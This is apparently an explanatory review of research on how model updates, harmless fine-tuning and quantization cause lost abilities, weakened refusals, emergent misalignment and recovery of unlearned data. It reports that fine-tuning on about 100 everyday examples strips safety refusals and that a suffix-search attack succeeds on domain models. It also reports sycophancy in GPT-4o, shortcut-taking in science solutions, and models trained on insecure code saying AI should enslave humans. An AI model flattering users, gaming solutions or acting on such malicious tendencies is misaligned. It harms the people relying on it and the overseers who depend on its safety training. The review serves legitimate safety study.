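Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, used the same prompt to have successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the results with human grades. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, 2.3% of judgments went from correct to incorrect, compared with 28.0% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. The paper describes the 28.0% as a share of the older model's correct judgments,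 but it must be a share of all judgments, because GPT's accuracy fell by more than 20 points from about 58%, and losing 28% of the correct judgments would have lowered it by only 16.

With a more elaborate prompt that had the models answer a list of questions about each passage, the same GPT update had a negative flip rate of only 11.5%, and accuracy rose. The negative flip rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the update.

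Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on six benchmarks. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The most extreme result was on a set of competition math problems, where version 0.3 of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model failed 248 of the 449 problems that version 0.2 had solved, even though its overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

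Sheng and Lu ran each item once per model. Yu and colleagues repeated runs only for the Gemini Flash models on one dataset, where overall accuracy hardly varied. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each of 2,000 questions ten times and counted a loss only if the share of correct answers fell by more than random variation would explain. The questions came from four subjects in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that Sheng and Lu also used. The table gives all losses as shares of all items.

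| Update | Test | Change in accuracy, in points | Items lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite | Grading passages (Yu and colleagues) | +3 and +7 on two datasets | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini | Grading passages (Yu and colleagues) | −20 and −22 on two datasets | 28.0% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro, one try (Sheng and Lu) | +14.2 | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro, one try (Sheng and Lu) | −0.6 | 9.2% |
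| Qwen2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro, one try (Sheng and Lu) | +2.1 | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro, ten tries (Cacioli) | +2.8 | 12.7% |

The two Qwen rows have similar results despite their different methods. Except in the GPT row, the size of the loss is barely related to the change in average accuracy. Gemma, for example, gained 14 points but still lost 7% of the items.

These tests have right answers, so none of them would have caught excessive flattery. Two other studies examined behavior. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) scored models on 30 emotional-support scenarios. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than its predecessor on restraint in giving advice (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17), but the drop was not apparent from its overall score. GPT-5.4 later regained 1.71 points. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) audited 2,577 solutions to science problems for shortcuts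 that reach an answer without the proper reasoning. Shortcuts became rarer with each new version of GPT and Gemini Pro, and of Claude Opus up to 4.7, but Opus 4.8 took more shortcuts than 4.7 and was less accurate.

### Lost, hidden or merely unlucky

Some negative flips happen by chance. Suppose two versions of a model reliably answer the same 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly and choose at random on the other 400. Each version scores about 700. The old version gets about 100 of its random choices right, and the new version misses about 75 of those questions, so the negative flip rate is about 7.5% even though the model has lost no ability.

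Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, subtract an estimate of such flips. They multiply the share of lucky answers before training by the overall error rate afterwards. In the example, this is 10% × 30%, or 3%, which removes less than half of the effect. The estimate is too low here because it doesn't account for both versions guessing at the same questions.

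Repeating each question is a better safeguard. In a comparison of Llama 3 and 3.1, Cacioli found that 83 of 329 changes seen in single runs were within the noise. For Qwen, half of the reliable changes, in either direction, affected at least nine in ten answers to a question. A check that shuffled the version labels could not rule out chance as an explanation for the number of Qwen losses, but chance is an unlikely explanation for such large changes on single questions.

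A drop in score that persists when a test is repeated may still not mean the model has forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models before and after further training and found mostly low to moderate losses, with larger ones on questions about culture and general knowledge. Some of the models trained on code put their answers inside a program, or gave a number when the test required the letter of an option, and the automatic grader marked these answers wrong. Yu and colleagues saw something similar with their elaborate prompt. In 18.3% of the regressions they classified between versions of Gemini Flash, the newer model reasoned soundly but then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning.

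Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested directly whether seemingly forgotten knowledge is gone. They had noticed that a few examples could bring back refusals lost in fine-tuning, and they built a cleaner case with invented biographies. A small model learned facts about 100,000 people and how to answer questions about them. The researchers then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%. The retraining contained none of the tested answers, so the model must have kept them. At the end of the training on new people, the same procedure still restored accuracy to 96%.

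Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how new training can hide old facts. They taught a model about two groups of invented people, A and B, with separate lists of possible answers, such as different cities. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Early on, this pushed the model toward B's answers for every question, and it stopped giving A's. For an old fact a, let Δ_a be the change, since this training began, in the scores that the model gives to the possible answers. The change has two parts:

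Δ_a = c + d_a

Here c is the average change across group A's facts of the same kind, such as hometowns, and d_a is the remaining change specific to each fact. When the researchers subtracted c, the model recalled almost all of group A's facts again. With more training on the new people alone, c partly shrank and some of the facts came back by themselves. Meanwhile, d_a kept growing and gradually erased the old facts, which is ordinary forgetting.

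The same work includes a test on OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on real text. Removing the strongest single direction from each weight update largely restored the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. This evidence so far comes from one fairly small model.

A regression is good evidence of a latent ability when the loss persists over repeated trials and the old answers return without anyone teaching them again. Whether an unwanted behavior was latent depends instead on what the old version could already do. The evidence that GPT-4o's sycophancy was latent is fairly strong. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time before the update, and the March version already flattered people. That flattery also means the sycophancy was not strictly dormant. Training had held it down to a milder tendency, and the update made it conspicuous.

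It is less clear how much of the model's frankness remained in the April weights. OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly, which makes sense only if the updated model could still give more balanced answers when told to. The company has not published how well the edit worked. There is also no negative flip rate for the update, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test to run on both versions. Giving GG and HH the same few hundred flawed business plans, several times each, would have provided that rate.

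## Fine-tuning that undoes safety training

Many organizations take a model that another company built and fine-tune it for their own purposes, such as answering medical or legal questions. Even if the training data contains nothing harmful, the fine-tuned model may comply with dangerous requests that the original refused. One explanation is that safety training suppresses the ability to answer such requests without removing it. This explanation draws heavily on 2023 experiments by Jain and colleagues, who gave small models a known ability, seemingly trained it away, and then looked for it inside the network.

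### Counting one letter, then another

Jain and colleagues compiled short programs directly into the weights of some networks, so those networks were certain to have the ability being studied, and trained others on strings of letters from an artificial grammar. They counted an ability as present if a linear readout from some layer gave the right answers, even when the model's output was wrong.

In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, a model learned to count letters from examples that almost always asked for a and only 0.1% of the time for b. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that contained exactly one more b than a. In "abbcab", a occurs twice and b three times, so counting a and adding 1 gives the right answer. In "aaab", the same method gives 4 instead of 1. The fine-tuned model did well on strings like "abbcab" and badly on strings like "aaab", as one would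 expect if it had put a wrapper around its old ability, adding 1 to its count of a, and never learned to count b. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the model counted a correctly again and got worse at the new task.

The researchers also trained the model to count *a* again. It reached perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps, modestly faster than a comparison model that had started out counting *b*, which needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate (larger changes at each step) to learn to count *a*. The old ability came back much faster, within 100 to 1,000 steps, when *b* had been common in the original training and the model did not need a wrapper.

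Jain and colleagues ran a test with a better control, using children's stories. They trained models on stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control model had never seen a twist before this last stage. After the most effective method of removal, twists appeared in 12% of the model's stories, the same as for the control. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps it was 69% or 81%, compared with 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. The model that had seen twists before was ahead in every comparison at 30 and 300 steps, but almost every percentage is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on about 16 stories.

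### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied two open chat models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). As released, the models complied with 6% and 7% of the harmful requests in a standard test. Extra safety training on 256 examples lowered this attack success rate to 0%. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They went through the examples five times in batches of 20, for only 25 weight updates in total.

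The table shows what happened to the models with extra safety training. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LoRA is a common method that trains a separate adapter.

| Model and method | Attack success after 100 examples | Attack success after 5,000 | MMLU before | MMLU after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 85.7% | 74.8% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama, LoRA | 24.5% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 67.5% |
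| Qwen, all weights | 72.4% | 69.4% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen, LoRA | 0.1% | 21.2% | 74.0% | 74.1% |

Guo and colleagues emphasize that general ability fell far less than refusals did. This is clearly true of Qwen, which lost 3 points on MMLU, but Llama lost 14. Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so Llama lost about a third of its margin over chance. Some of its drop in refusals may therefore reflect a general decline in ability.

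The 85.7% figure is also near the upper end of what a customer might see. It comes from fine-tuning all the weights at two and a half times the learning rate that the researchers used for the safety training. Many organizations use LoRA because it is cheaper, and with 100 examples it did much less damage to the safety training. With 5,000 examples, LoRA gave less protection, especially for Llama.

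More safety training before fine-tuning helped only a little. Llama's attack success rate rose to 75.4% without the extra 256 safety examples, which was lower than with them, and to 59.6% with 10,000 examples. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another collection of harmless instructions, produced rates between 64.5% and 79.6% across both models and all three levels of safety training.

Tests that use only plainly worded harmful requests can miss safety problems in models fine-tuned for real use. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five public models for medicine, law or finance. The three based on Llama 2 refused all 100 plainly worded harmful requests, while a medical model based on Gemma 2 complied with 1% and a financial one with 21%. But an automated attack that searches for text to add to a request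 succeeded 31% to 66% of the time, depending on the model.

### Recognition without refusal

According to Guo and colleagues, a model learns about harmful subjects in its original training on huge amounts of text. Safety training then links the model's internal signs of a harmful request to the words of a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning disturbs this link, mostly in the last layers. The internal signs of a harmful request are still present, but the opening words of an ordinary answer now score higher than "Sorry".

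To look for the lost signal, the researchers applied the model's final readout to the state after every layer, at the point where the answer begins. They compared the best-scoring token from a list of refusal words with the best from a list of compliant ones:

margin = highest refusal score − highest compliance score

In the safe model, the margin became positive toward the end of the network. In the fine-tuned model, refusal scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but compliance scores rose earlier and further, so the margin stayed negative. For example, "Sorry" might score 14 in both models, while "Sure" scores 11 in the safe model and 16 in the fine-tuned one.

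Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals were to small changes in the weights. For each harmful request i, let g_i be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, a list of numbers that gives the effect of slightly changing each weight in one block of the network. The sharpness of the block is the largest eigenvalue of

F = (1/N) Σ g_i g_iᵀ

which is the average squared effect of a change in the most sensitive direction. After fine-tuning on 100 examples, sharpness in part of the last layer was 11.2 times as high for refusals. For correct answers to science questions, in a model that had been through training on such questions instead, the increase was only 1.2-fold.

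The contrast between 11.2 and 1.2 is weaker evidence than it looks, because these gradients grow whenever the target answer becomes unlikely. If the first word of a refusal has probability p, the gradient with respect to that word's score is 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.9 when p is 0.1. Fine-tuning had made refusals unlikely and left most of the science answers intact, so sharpness would have risen more for refusals wherever in the network the damage had occurred. The location of the rise is better evidence, because sharpness for refusals rose in the final layers but kept falling in the middle ones, and p alone does not explain that difference.

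The third test was activation patching, in which researchers copy the internal state of one model into another during a calculation. Guo and colleagues gave both models the same harmful request and copied the safe model's state after a given layer into the fine-tuned model. They measured the effect as

effect = (margin with patch − margin without) / (safe model's margin − margin without)

If the safe model has a margin of 3 and the fine-tuned model has a margin of −2, a patch that raises the fine-tuned model's margin to 2.85 closes 4.85 of the 5-point gap, an effect of 97%. Patching the last layer had an effect of 96.9%, and the reverse patch made the safe model's margin negative. However, only the final readout follows the last layer, so copying that layer's output carries over almost the entire answer, wherever the two models began to differ. The weaker effect of patches in earlier layers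 is more informative, because it means that the fine-tuned model's later layers could still turn a state from the safe model toward compliance.

Chhabra and colleagues found damage earlier in the network. In the medical Llama 2 model, layer 13 contributed about a quarter less to the refusal signal than in the original model. Almost none of the loss came from changes to that layer's own weights, so it must have come from earlier layers. The model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests had also become harder to tell apart. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have weakened this model's recognition of harmful requests as well as the link between recognition and refusal. Both findings could be right, since the models and their training differ and a measurement at layer 13 cannot detect what happens in later layers.

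### Conflicting gradients and other explanations

Earlier researchers blamed a small number of training examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Let s be the gradient of the loss on safety examples, where a lower loss means more reliable refusals, and g the gradient of the loss on a harmless example. A training step with learning rate η moves the weights by −ηg, which changes the safety loss by approximately

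ΔL ≈ −η (s · g) + ½ η² gᵀHg

Here H describes the curvature of the safety loss. If s · g is negative, the first term is positive and refusals become less reliable. In that case, leaving out the examples with the strongest conflict should preserve most refusals. But the second term can raise the loss even without any conflict, because the step moves the weights away from a point where refusals worked well.

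Guo and colleagues tested this by using two published methods to rank Alpaca examples by conflict, then training Llama on the 100 with the least conflict under each method. For the model with 256 extra safety examples, attack success was 54.2% with one method and 61.8% with the other, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples. Across three levels of safety training, the low-conflict examples did less damage than random ones in five of six comparisons and more in the sixth (70.6% against 63.4%). Conflict therefore seems to explain part of the loss, but every version of Llama trained on low-conflict examples still complied with more than half of the harmful requests. The test does not completely rule out conflict as the cause of the rest, because even the lowest-ranked examples may still conflict to some degree.

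In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of refusals to the change in behavior that training demands. A chat model sometimes refuses a harmless question, perhaps because the wording resembles a dangerous one. Training it to answer such questions teaches it to replace refusals with answers, and this can carry over to harmful requests. A judge scored responses from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). On one set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 averaged 2.82 after training on harmless questions of this type and 1.13 after training on ordinary Alpaca data.

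The training method probably explains much of the difference between the score of 1.13 and the collapse that Guo and colleagues saw in the same model with similar data. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, and when Guo and colleagues used LoRA on the released version of Llama, attacks succeeded only 2.4% of the time after 100 examples.

Wang and colleagues' explanation, overcoming refusals, cannot easily account for what happened when Guo and colleagues changed all the weights, because models refuse few ordinary instructions. In one selection of 100 Alpaca examples that Wang and colleagues checked, the original model refused 2%. Overcoming refusals fits data full of questions that a model tends to refuse, while damage to a delicate route fits large, unselective changes to the weights. An organization that fine-tunes a model on questions about medicines or computer security could run into both problems.

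### Repairing refusals

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 100 harmless examples. Ten safety examples then brought attack success back to 0% in both. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. This quick repair suggests that much of the earlier safety training had survived. Zheng and colleagues had noticed the same thing before they began working with invented biographies.

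The rate alone does not show that the repaired model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would also score 0%. Scores on MMLU and similar tests stayed mostly stable, with one drop of 10.6 points on a set of yes-or-no questions. But these tests are a weak check on excessive refusal. The usual software compares the probabilities of the possible answers, so the model cannot write a refusal.

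Refusals also partly returned without any training. When the researchers started the answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry", attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge about safety had survived, since the phrase adds none. The evidence would be stronger if the same opening had left answers to harmless questions unchanged, because "I'm sorry" usually introduces a refusal or an apology, and a model may continue that way whatever the question was.

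Chhabra and colleagues repaired models by editing their weights directly. They first computed a refusal direction r in the original model, the difference between its average internal states for harmful and for harmless requests. They then changed a block of weights W in the fine-tuned model to

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W̃

where W̃ is the part of W that is most active on harmful requests and α sets the strength of the edit. Harmful requests should receive a strong push toward refusal and harmless ones almost none. The financial Gemma model went from complying with 21% of plain harmful requests to 0%, and the success rate of the automated attack fell from 66% to 1%. The financial Llama model improved much less, from 62% to 47%. On 1,000 harmless instructions, the share of mistaken refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points.

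In a preliminary comparison on the medical Llama model, using a simpler form of the edit, the attack's success rate fell to 4% with the original model's refusal direction and to 25% with the fine-tuned model's own. An organization that wants this option should therefore keep the original weights, or at least the direction computed from them. The method also needs some tuning because the best α differs between models.

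### Insecure code and broad misconduct

Fine-tuning can do more than weaken refusals. In February 2025, Betley and other researchers reported that training a model to write insecure code had made it malicious on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the interests or intentions of the people a model is supposed to serve. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments and adds new ones.

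In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer was code with a security flaw and no comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. But when they asked it everyday questions, it sometimes claimed that AI should enslave humans or praised Nazi ideology. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. These eight questions bring out the effect unusually well, and on a wider set of 48, the rate for the fine-tuned GPT-4o was 6%.

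Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues concluded that the intent the answers imply matters more than the code. A person who slips security flaws into a program without telling anyone is probably untrustworthy in other ways too, and the model seems to have generalized in the same way.

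The misconduct also differs from the loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code usually kept refusing openly harmful requests, while models that the researchers had trained to accept such requests did not become broadly malicious. A developer who checked only refusals would probably miss emergent misalignment. Some models that had seemed normal also gave misaligned answers when the researchers asked them to reply in the form of Python code, which resembled their training data.

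*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets the phenomenon as an erosion of safety training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, one from before its maker trained it to be a helpful assistant and one from after. Both became misaligned, and the rate was higher in the earlier version, which only continued text and had no safety training to erode. The team warns against relying on the exact rates, because some answers to the code-like questions were hard to classify as either insecure code or broader misconduct. Still, the result suggests that safety training partly holds the misconduct back and that something else produces it.

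### Characters from the training data

Text from the internet contains many kinds of speaker, from teachers to fictional villains, and a language model has to imitate them all to predict the text well. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the resulting patterns of behavior "personas". If insecure code is typical of a malicious speaker, a model fine-tuned on such code may fit it most easily by becoming more like that speaker on every subject.

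Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such personas inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features correspond to recognizable themes, including one the researchers named the "toxic persona". It became more active after training on insecure code, and adjusting it could produce or suppress the misconduct. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that other features become less active, and that turning some of them up again also restores good behavior.

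Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this work on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, and another on good advice about the same subject. The bad advice led to misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, the good advice less than 0.5%. For each feature i, they computed

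Δ_i = average activity after bad advice − average activity after good advice

The subtraction removes changes that come only from training on a particular kind of text, such as medical text. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to get around a model's restrictions had become more active, while features for refusals and empathy had become less active.

To test whether a feature causes misconduct, the researchers added a multiple of its direction to the internal state of a model trained on good advice. In Gemma 3, adding one feature for a harmful persona produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after training on bad advice. Only about a fifth of the features they had selected caused misconduct. Randomly chosen features with similar shifts almost never did, with average rates of 0.2% or less in the three models tested. Turning features down in the misaligned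 models reduced misconduct to about 1% in the best cases.

Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. Many were about fictional villains, domination or coercion. Fine-tuning on these documents mostly made the models incoherent and did not reliably make them malicious. Fine-tuning on new questions and answers that a language model wrote on the same themes made Gemma 3 give misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the themes came from random documents. Almost all known demonstrations of emergent misalignment use text written by language models, so it is unclear how often an organization's own documents would cause it.

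### A persona found before the training

Researchers found the features in these studies by comparing models after fine-tuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, instead looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any further fine-tuning, then tested its role in fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing a careful speaker. Because the answer was identical, the difference in the model's internal state reflected who was supposedly speaking. Across four unrelated fields, including medicine and programming, these differences lay largely in the same few directions, with an overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

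Let U contain these directions as columns. During fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf removed them from every internal state h:

h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

Removing the persona directions reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. When Nadaf added the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, the rate rose as the directions were added more strongly, reaching 45.4%.

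Neither result is as decisive as it first appears. The directions come from a prompt that asked for recklessness, so adding them would be expected to make the model reckless. Removing them also kept the model from learning the bad advice itself, which left it no narrow lesson to generalize from. The removal did not block all learning, since training on good advice worked normally under the same restriction. But Nadaf cautions that both measurements depend on the same ratings of alignment, so they cannot show whether the model lost a malicious tendency or lost any ability to portray a bad character.

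When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, about a third of the misconduct disappeared. Editing them out of the weights worked no better. In one edited model, it took the same strength of addition to bring back the misconduct as before the edit, and about 97% of the persona had re-formed in the directions the edit was meant to clear. These directions therefore mattered more for acquiring the misconduct than for showing it later.

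The experiment also failed to reproduce a central finding of the original study, that insecure code causes more misalignment than the same code with an educational purpose. When Nadaf trained the model on that study's code data, the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measurement, the direction of the first training step. This may be because the effect is weak in a model of this size. Betley and colleagues found it nearly absent in weaker models, and they cite work in which the rate of misaligned answers mostly increased with model size.

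Another weakness of much of this research is its evaluation, which usually relies on a few open-ended questions and a language model to judge the answers, with fixed cutoffs for harmfulness and coherence. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge criticism that this method is unrealistic and sensitive to the choice of cutoffs, but point to a study in which such a judge agreed with two human raters on more than 90% of answers.

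### Reactivated or newly learned

A behavior that returns after new training was probably latent if that training did not teach it. A hundred everyday instructions do not explain how to commit a crime, so a model that can explain it afterwards must have had the knowledge before. The results of Guo and colleagues clearly meet this criterion for knowledge. It is less certain how much of the ability to refuse remained, because the ten-example repair did teach refusals, and Guo and colleagues do not compare it with the same ten examples given to a model that had never had safety training. Refusing is simple to learn, so such a model might also have needed only a few examples.

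In their experiment with plot twists, Jain and colleagues compared the retrained models with a control model. The retraining data contained twists, but the control model learned them more slowly from the same data, so the other models must have relearned them faster because of their earlier training. This is the cleanest evidence that fine-tuning can hide an ability and then revive it, although it comes from small models and few stories.

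Emergent misalignment reactivates existing behavior but may also involve new learning. Insecure code contains no opinions about enslaving humanity, so the content of those answers came from earlier training. Vetter and colleagues also mention experiments in which a few narrow examples in the prompt produced broad misconduct without any change to the weights. Fine-tuning may teach the model a new link between the malicious character and its role as an assistant. Their method could not have found an entirely new persona, because it only measures whether existing features become more or less active.

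The persona's origin is also unknown. Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already had instruction training, so the web text used in the original training is a plausible but unproven source. A direct test would be to train two models from scratch, one with stories about villains and domination and one without, and then fine-tune both on insecure code. If the model trained without those stories became much less malicious than the other, the persona would very likely have come from them. Vetter and colleagues considered such a test but could not afford the computing time.

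## Unlearned knowledge that returns after compression or retraining

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model, whereas safety training usually leaves dangerous knowledge in place. Developers may use unlearning to remove someone's private data, the text of a copyrighted novel or facts that could help people make biological weapons. Some unlearned models pass their tests and then regain much of the lost material when someone quantizes or fine-tunes them.

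### How developers make a model forget

Developers start with a forget set, which contains the examples whose influence they want to remove, and usually a retain set, which contains examples on which the model's behavior should stay the same. Ideally, the model ends up behaving as if it had never been trained on the forget set. Training a new model without those examples would achieve this, but doing so for every deletion request is too expensive, so developers adjust the existing weights.

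Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, describe the common methods. Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards, so that each step makes the forget set less probable. It has no natural stopping point and can quickly damage the model's answers on other subjects. Most methods therefore minimize a sum of two losses:

loss = L_forget + α L_retain

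L_forget falls as the model becomes less likely to produce the forget set. L_retain falls as the model gets closer to its old behavior on the retain set, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a gentler alternative to gradient ascent. It compares a text's current probability p with its probability p₀ in the original model, and scales each gradient update by σ(β log(p / p₀)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when p equals p₀. If β is 0.1, it drops to about 0.006 by the time every token of a 100-token text has become 40% less likely, so the updates shrink as the text becomes less likely.

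A third approach changes the model's internal states. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, in which training pushes the state for a text to be forgotten toward a random vector and keeps the states for retained texts where they were.

### How researchers score forgetting

MUSE, a widely used benchmark, tests forgetting on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. To measure verbatim recall, researchers give the model the beginnings of texts it should have forgotten and compare its continuations with the real ones. They also ask it questions about those texts and about texts it should still know. All three scores measure overlap with the correct wording on a scale from 0 to 100.

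Low verbatim recall is weak evidence that a model has forgotten what a passage says. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of exact copying. If the original token has a probability of at most 1/2 at 45 of the 50 positions in a passage, the model reproduces the passage with a probability of at most (1/2)^45, or about one in 35 trillion. But the model may still state the same facts in other words.

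Low scores on questions are ambiguous too, because the model may be withholding an answer or may have become worse at everything. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested 13 such measures on models that handle both images and text. They checked whether each could distinguish models that had seen the target material from models that had not, and whether it stayed reliable after quantization and relearning. BLEU, which counts matching sequences of words, did best overall. The measure that best separated the two groups was less robust to quantization and relearning.

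### Why rounding can undo unlearning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that 4-bit quantization can bring back text that a model was trained to forget. They attribute this to the low learning rates that developers use in unlearning to protect the model's other abilities. A typical rate is 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 in the original training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

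Suppose unlearning moves a weight by d, and the permitted values after quantization lie a distance D apart. The rounded value changes only if the weight crosses a midpoint between two permitted values, and these midpoints also lie D apart. If the weight is equally likely to start anywhere between two midpoints, the chance that the next one is within reach is

P(rounded value changes) = d / D, for d smaller than D

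*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives values for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Unlearning changes a weight by around 0.000001. The model is quantized to NF4, a 4-bit format whose permitted values are closer together near zero, where the smallest gap is about 0.00084. With that gap, roughly one weight in 840 rounds to a different value after unlearning, and where the gaps are wider, the share is even lower. The quantized versions of the original and unlearned models are therefore nearly identical.

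In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured how far the weights had moved in a model that had unlearned the MUSE news articles. The average weight had moved by about 0.00003, and over 99.9% of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. However, the values they could round to were 0.268 apart, over 300 times the gap that Sadhu and colleagues use. With the smaller gap, about one weight in 28 would have rounded to a different value.

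The knowledge does not necessarily return just because most weights keep the same rounded value. Few weights change their rounded value, but each one that does moves by the whole distance D, which is 840 times as far as unlearning moved it in the first example, so the average change over all the weights is still d. If unlearning works through many small changes that add up, part of its effect can survive rounding, with some added noise.

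### How much comes back

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results on the MUSE news articles with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The last row averages four methods, which pair either gradient ascent or NPO with one of two kinds of retain loss. Each entry gives the score at full precision, then after 4-bit quantization.

| Model | Verbatim recall | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles |
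|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Unlearned (average) | 7.8 → 31.5 | 34.7 → 51.5 | 32.3 → 47.6 |

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearned models keep about 13% of the original model's knowledge of these articles at full precision and 54% after 4-bit quantization. Its figures for the older methods are identical to the 2024 figures, so this is not an independent replication. The percentages match the unlearned models' verbatim recall scores divided by the original model's full-precision score of 58.4. But quantization also lowers the original model's score to 34.2, and the quantized unlearned models keep 92% of that.

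In the better-known figures from Zhang and colleagues, models unlearned with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before quantization and 83% after it. In their example from the Harry Potter books, the share rises from 13% to 89%, with the 89% measured relative to the quantized original model. The difference between the 83% and the 54% is therefore not evidence that the problem declined between 2024 and 2026.

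The right target for an unlearned model is the score of a model that never saw the forgotten articles. Such a model scores 33.1 rather than zero on questions about them, presumably because it can guess some answers or knows them from elsewhere. The unlearned models were close to this target before quantization and about 15 points above it afterwards.

Quantization also raised the score on questions about retained articles from 32.3 to 47.6, close to that of the original model after quantization. Unlearning had damaged this knowledge, and rounding the weights repaired most of the damage, as we would expect if rounding returned them to roughly their old values. Wang and colleagues instead emphasize that the model forgets only within a narrow region of possible weights, so a small change can undo the forgetting. That may also be true, but a random change would be unlikely to improve the answers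 about retained articles.

At 8 bits, the unlearned models scored about the same as at full precision. The permitted values are 16 times closer together than at 4 bits, so more of the small changes from unlearning survive. AWQ and GPTQ, which are more elaborate 4-bit quantization methods, gave almost the same results as simple rounding.

Sadhu and colleagues found much smaller recoveries. They put the gain in accuracy at 6 to 7 percentage points for gradient-based methods, but their main results range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 13.3 across the older methods, models and subjects.

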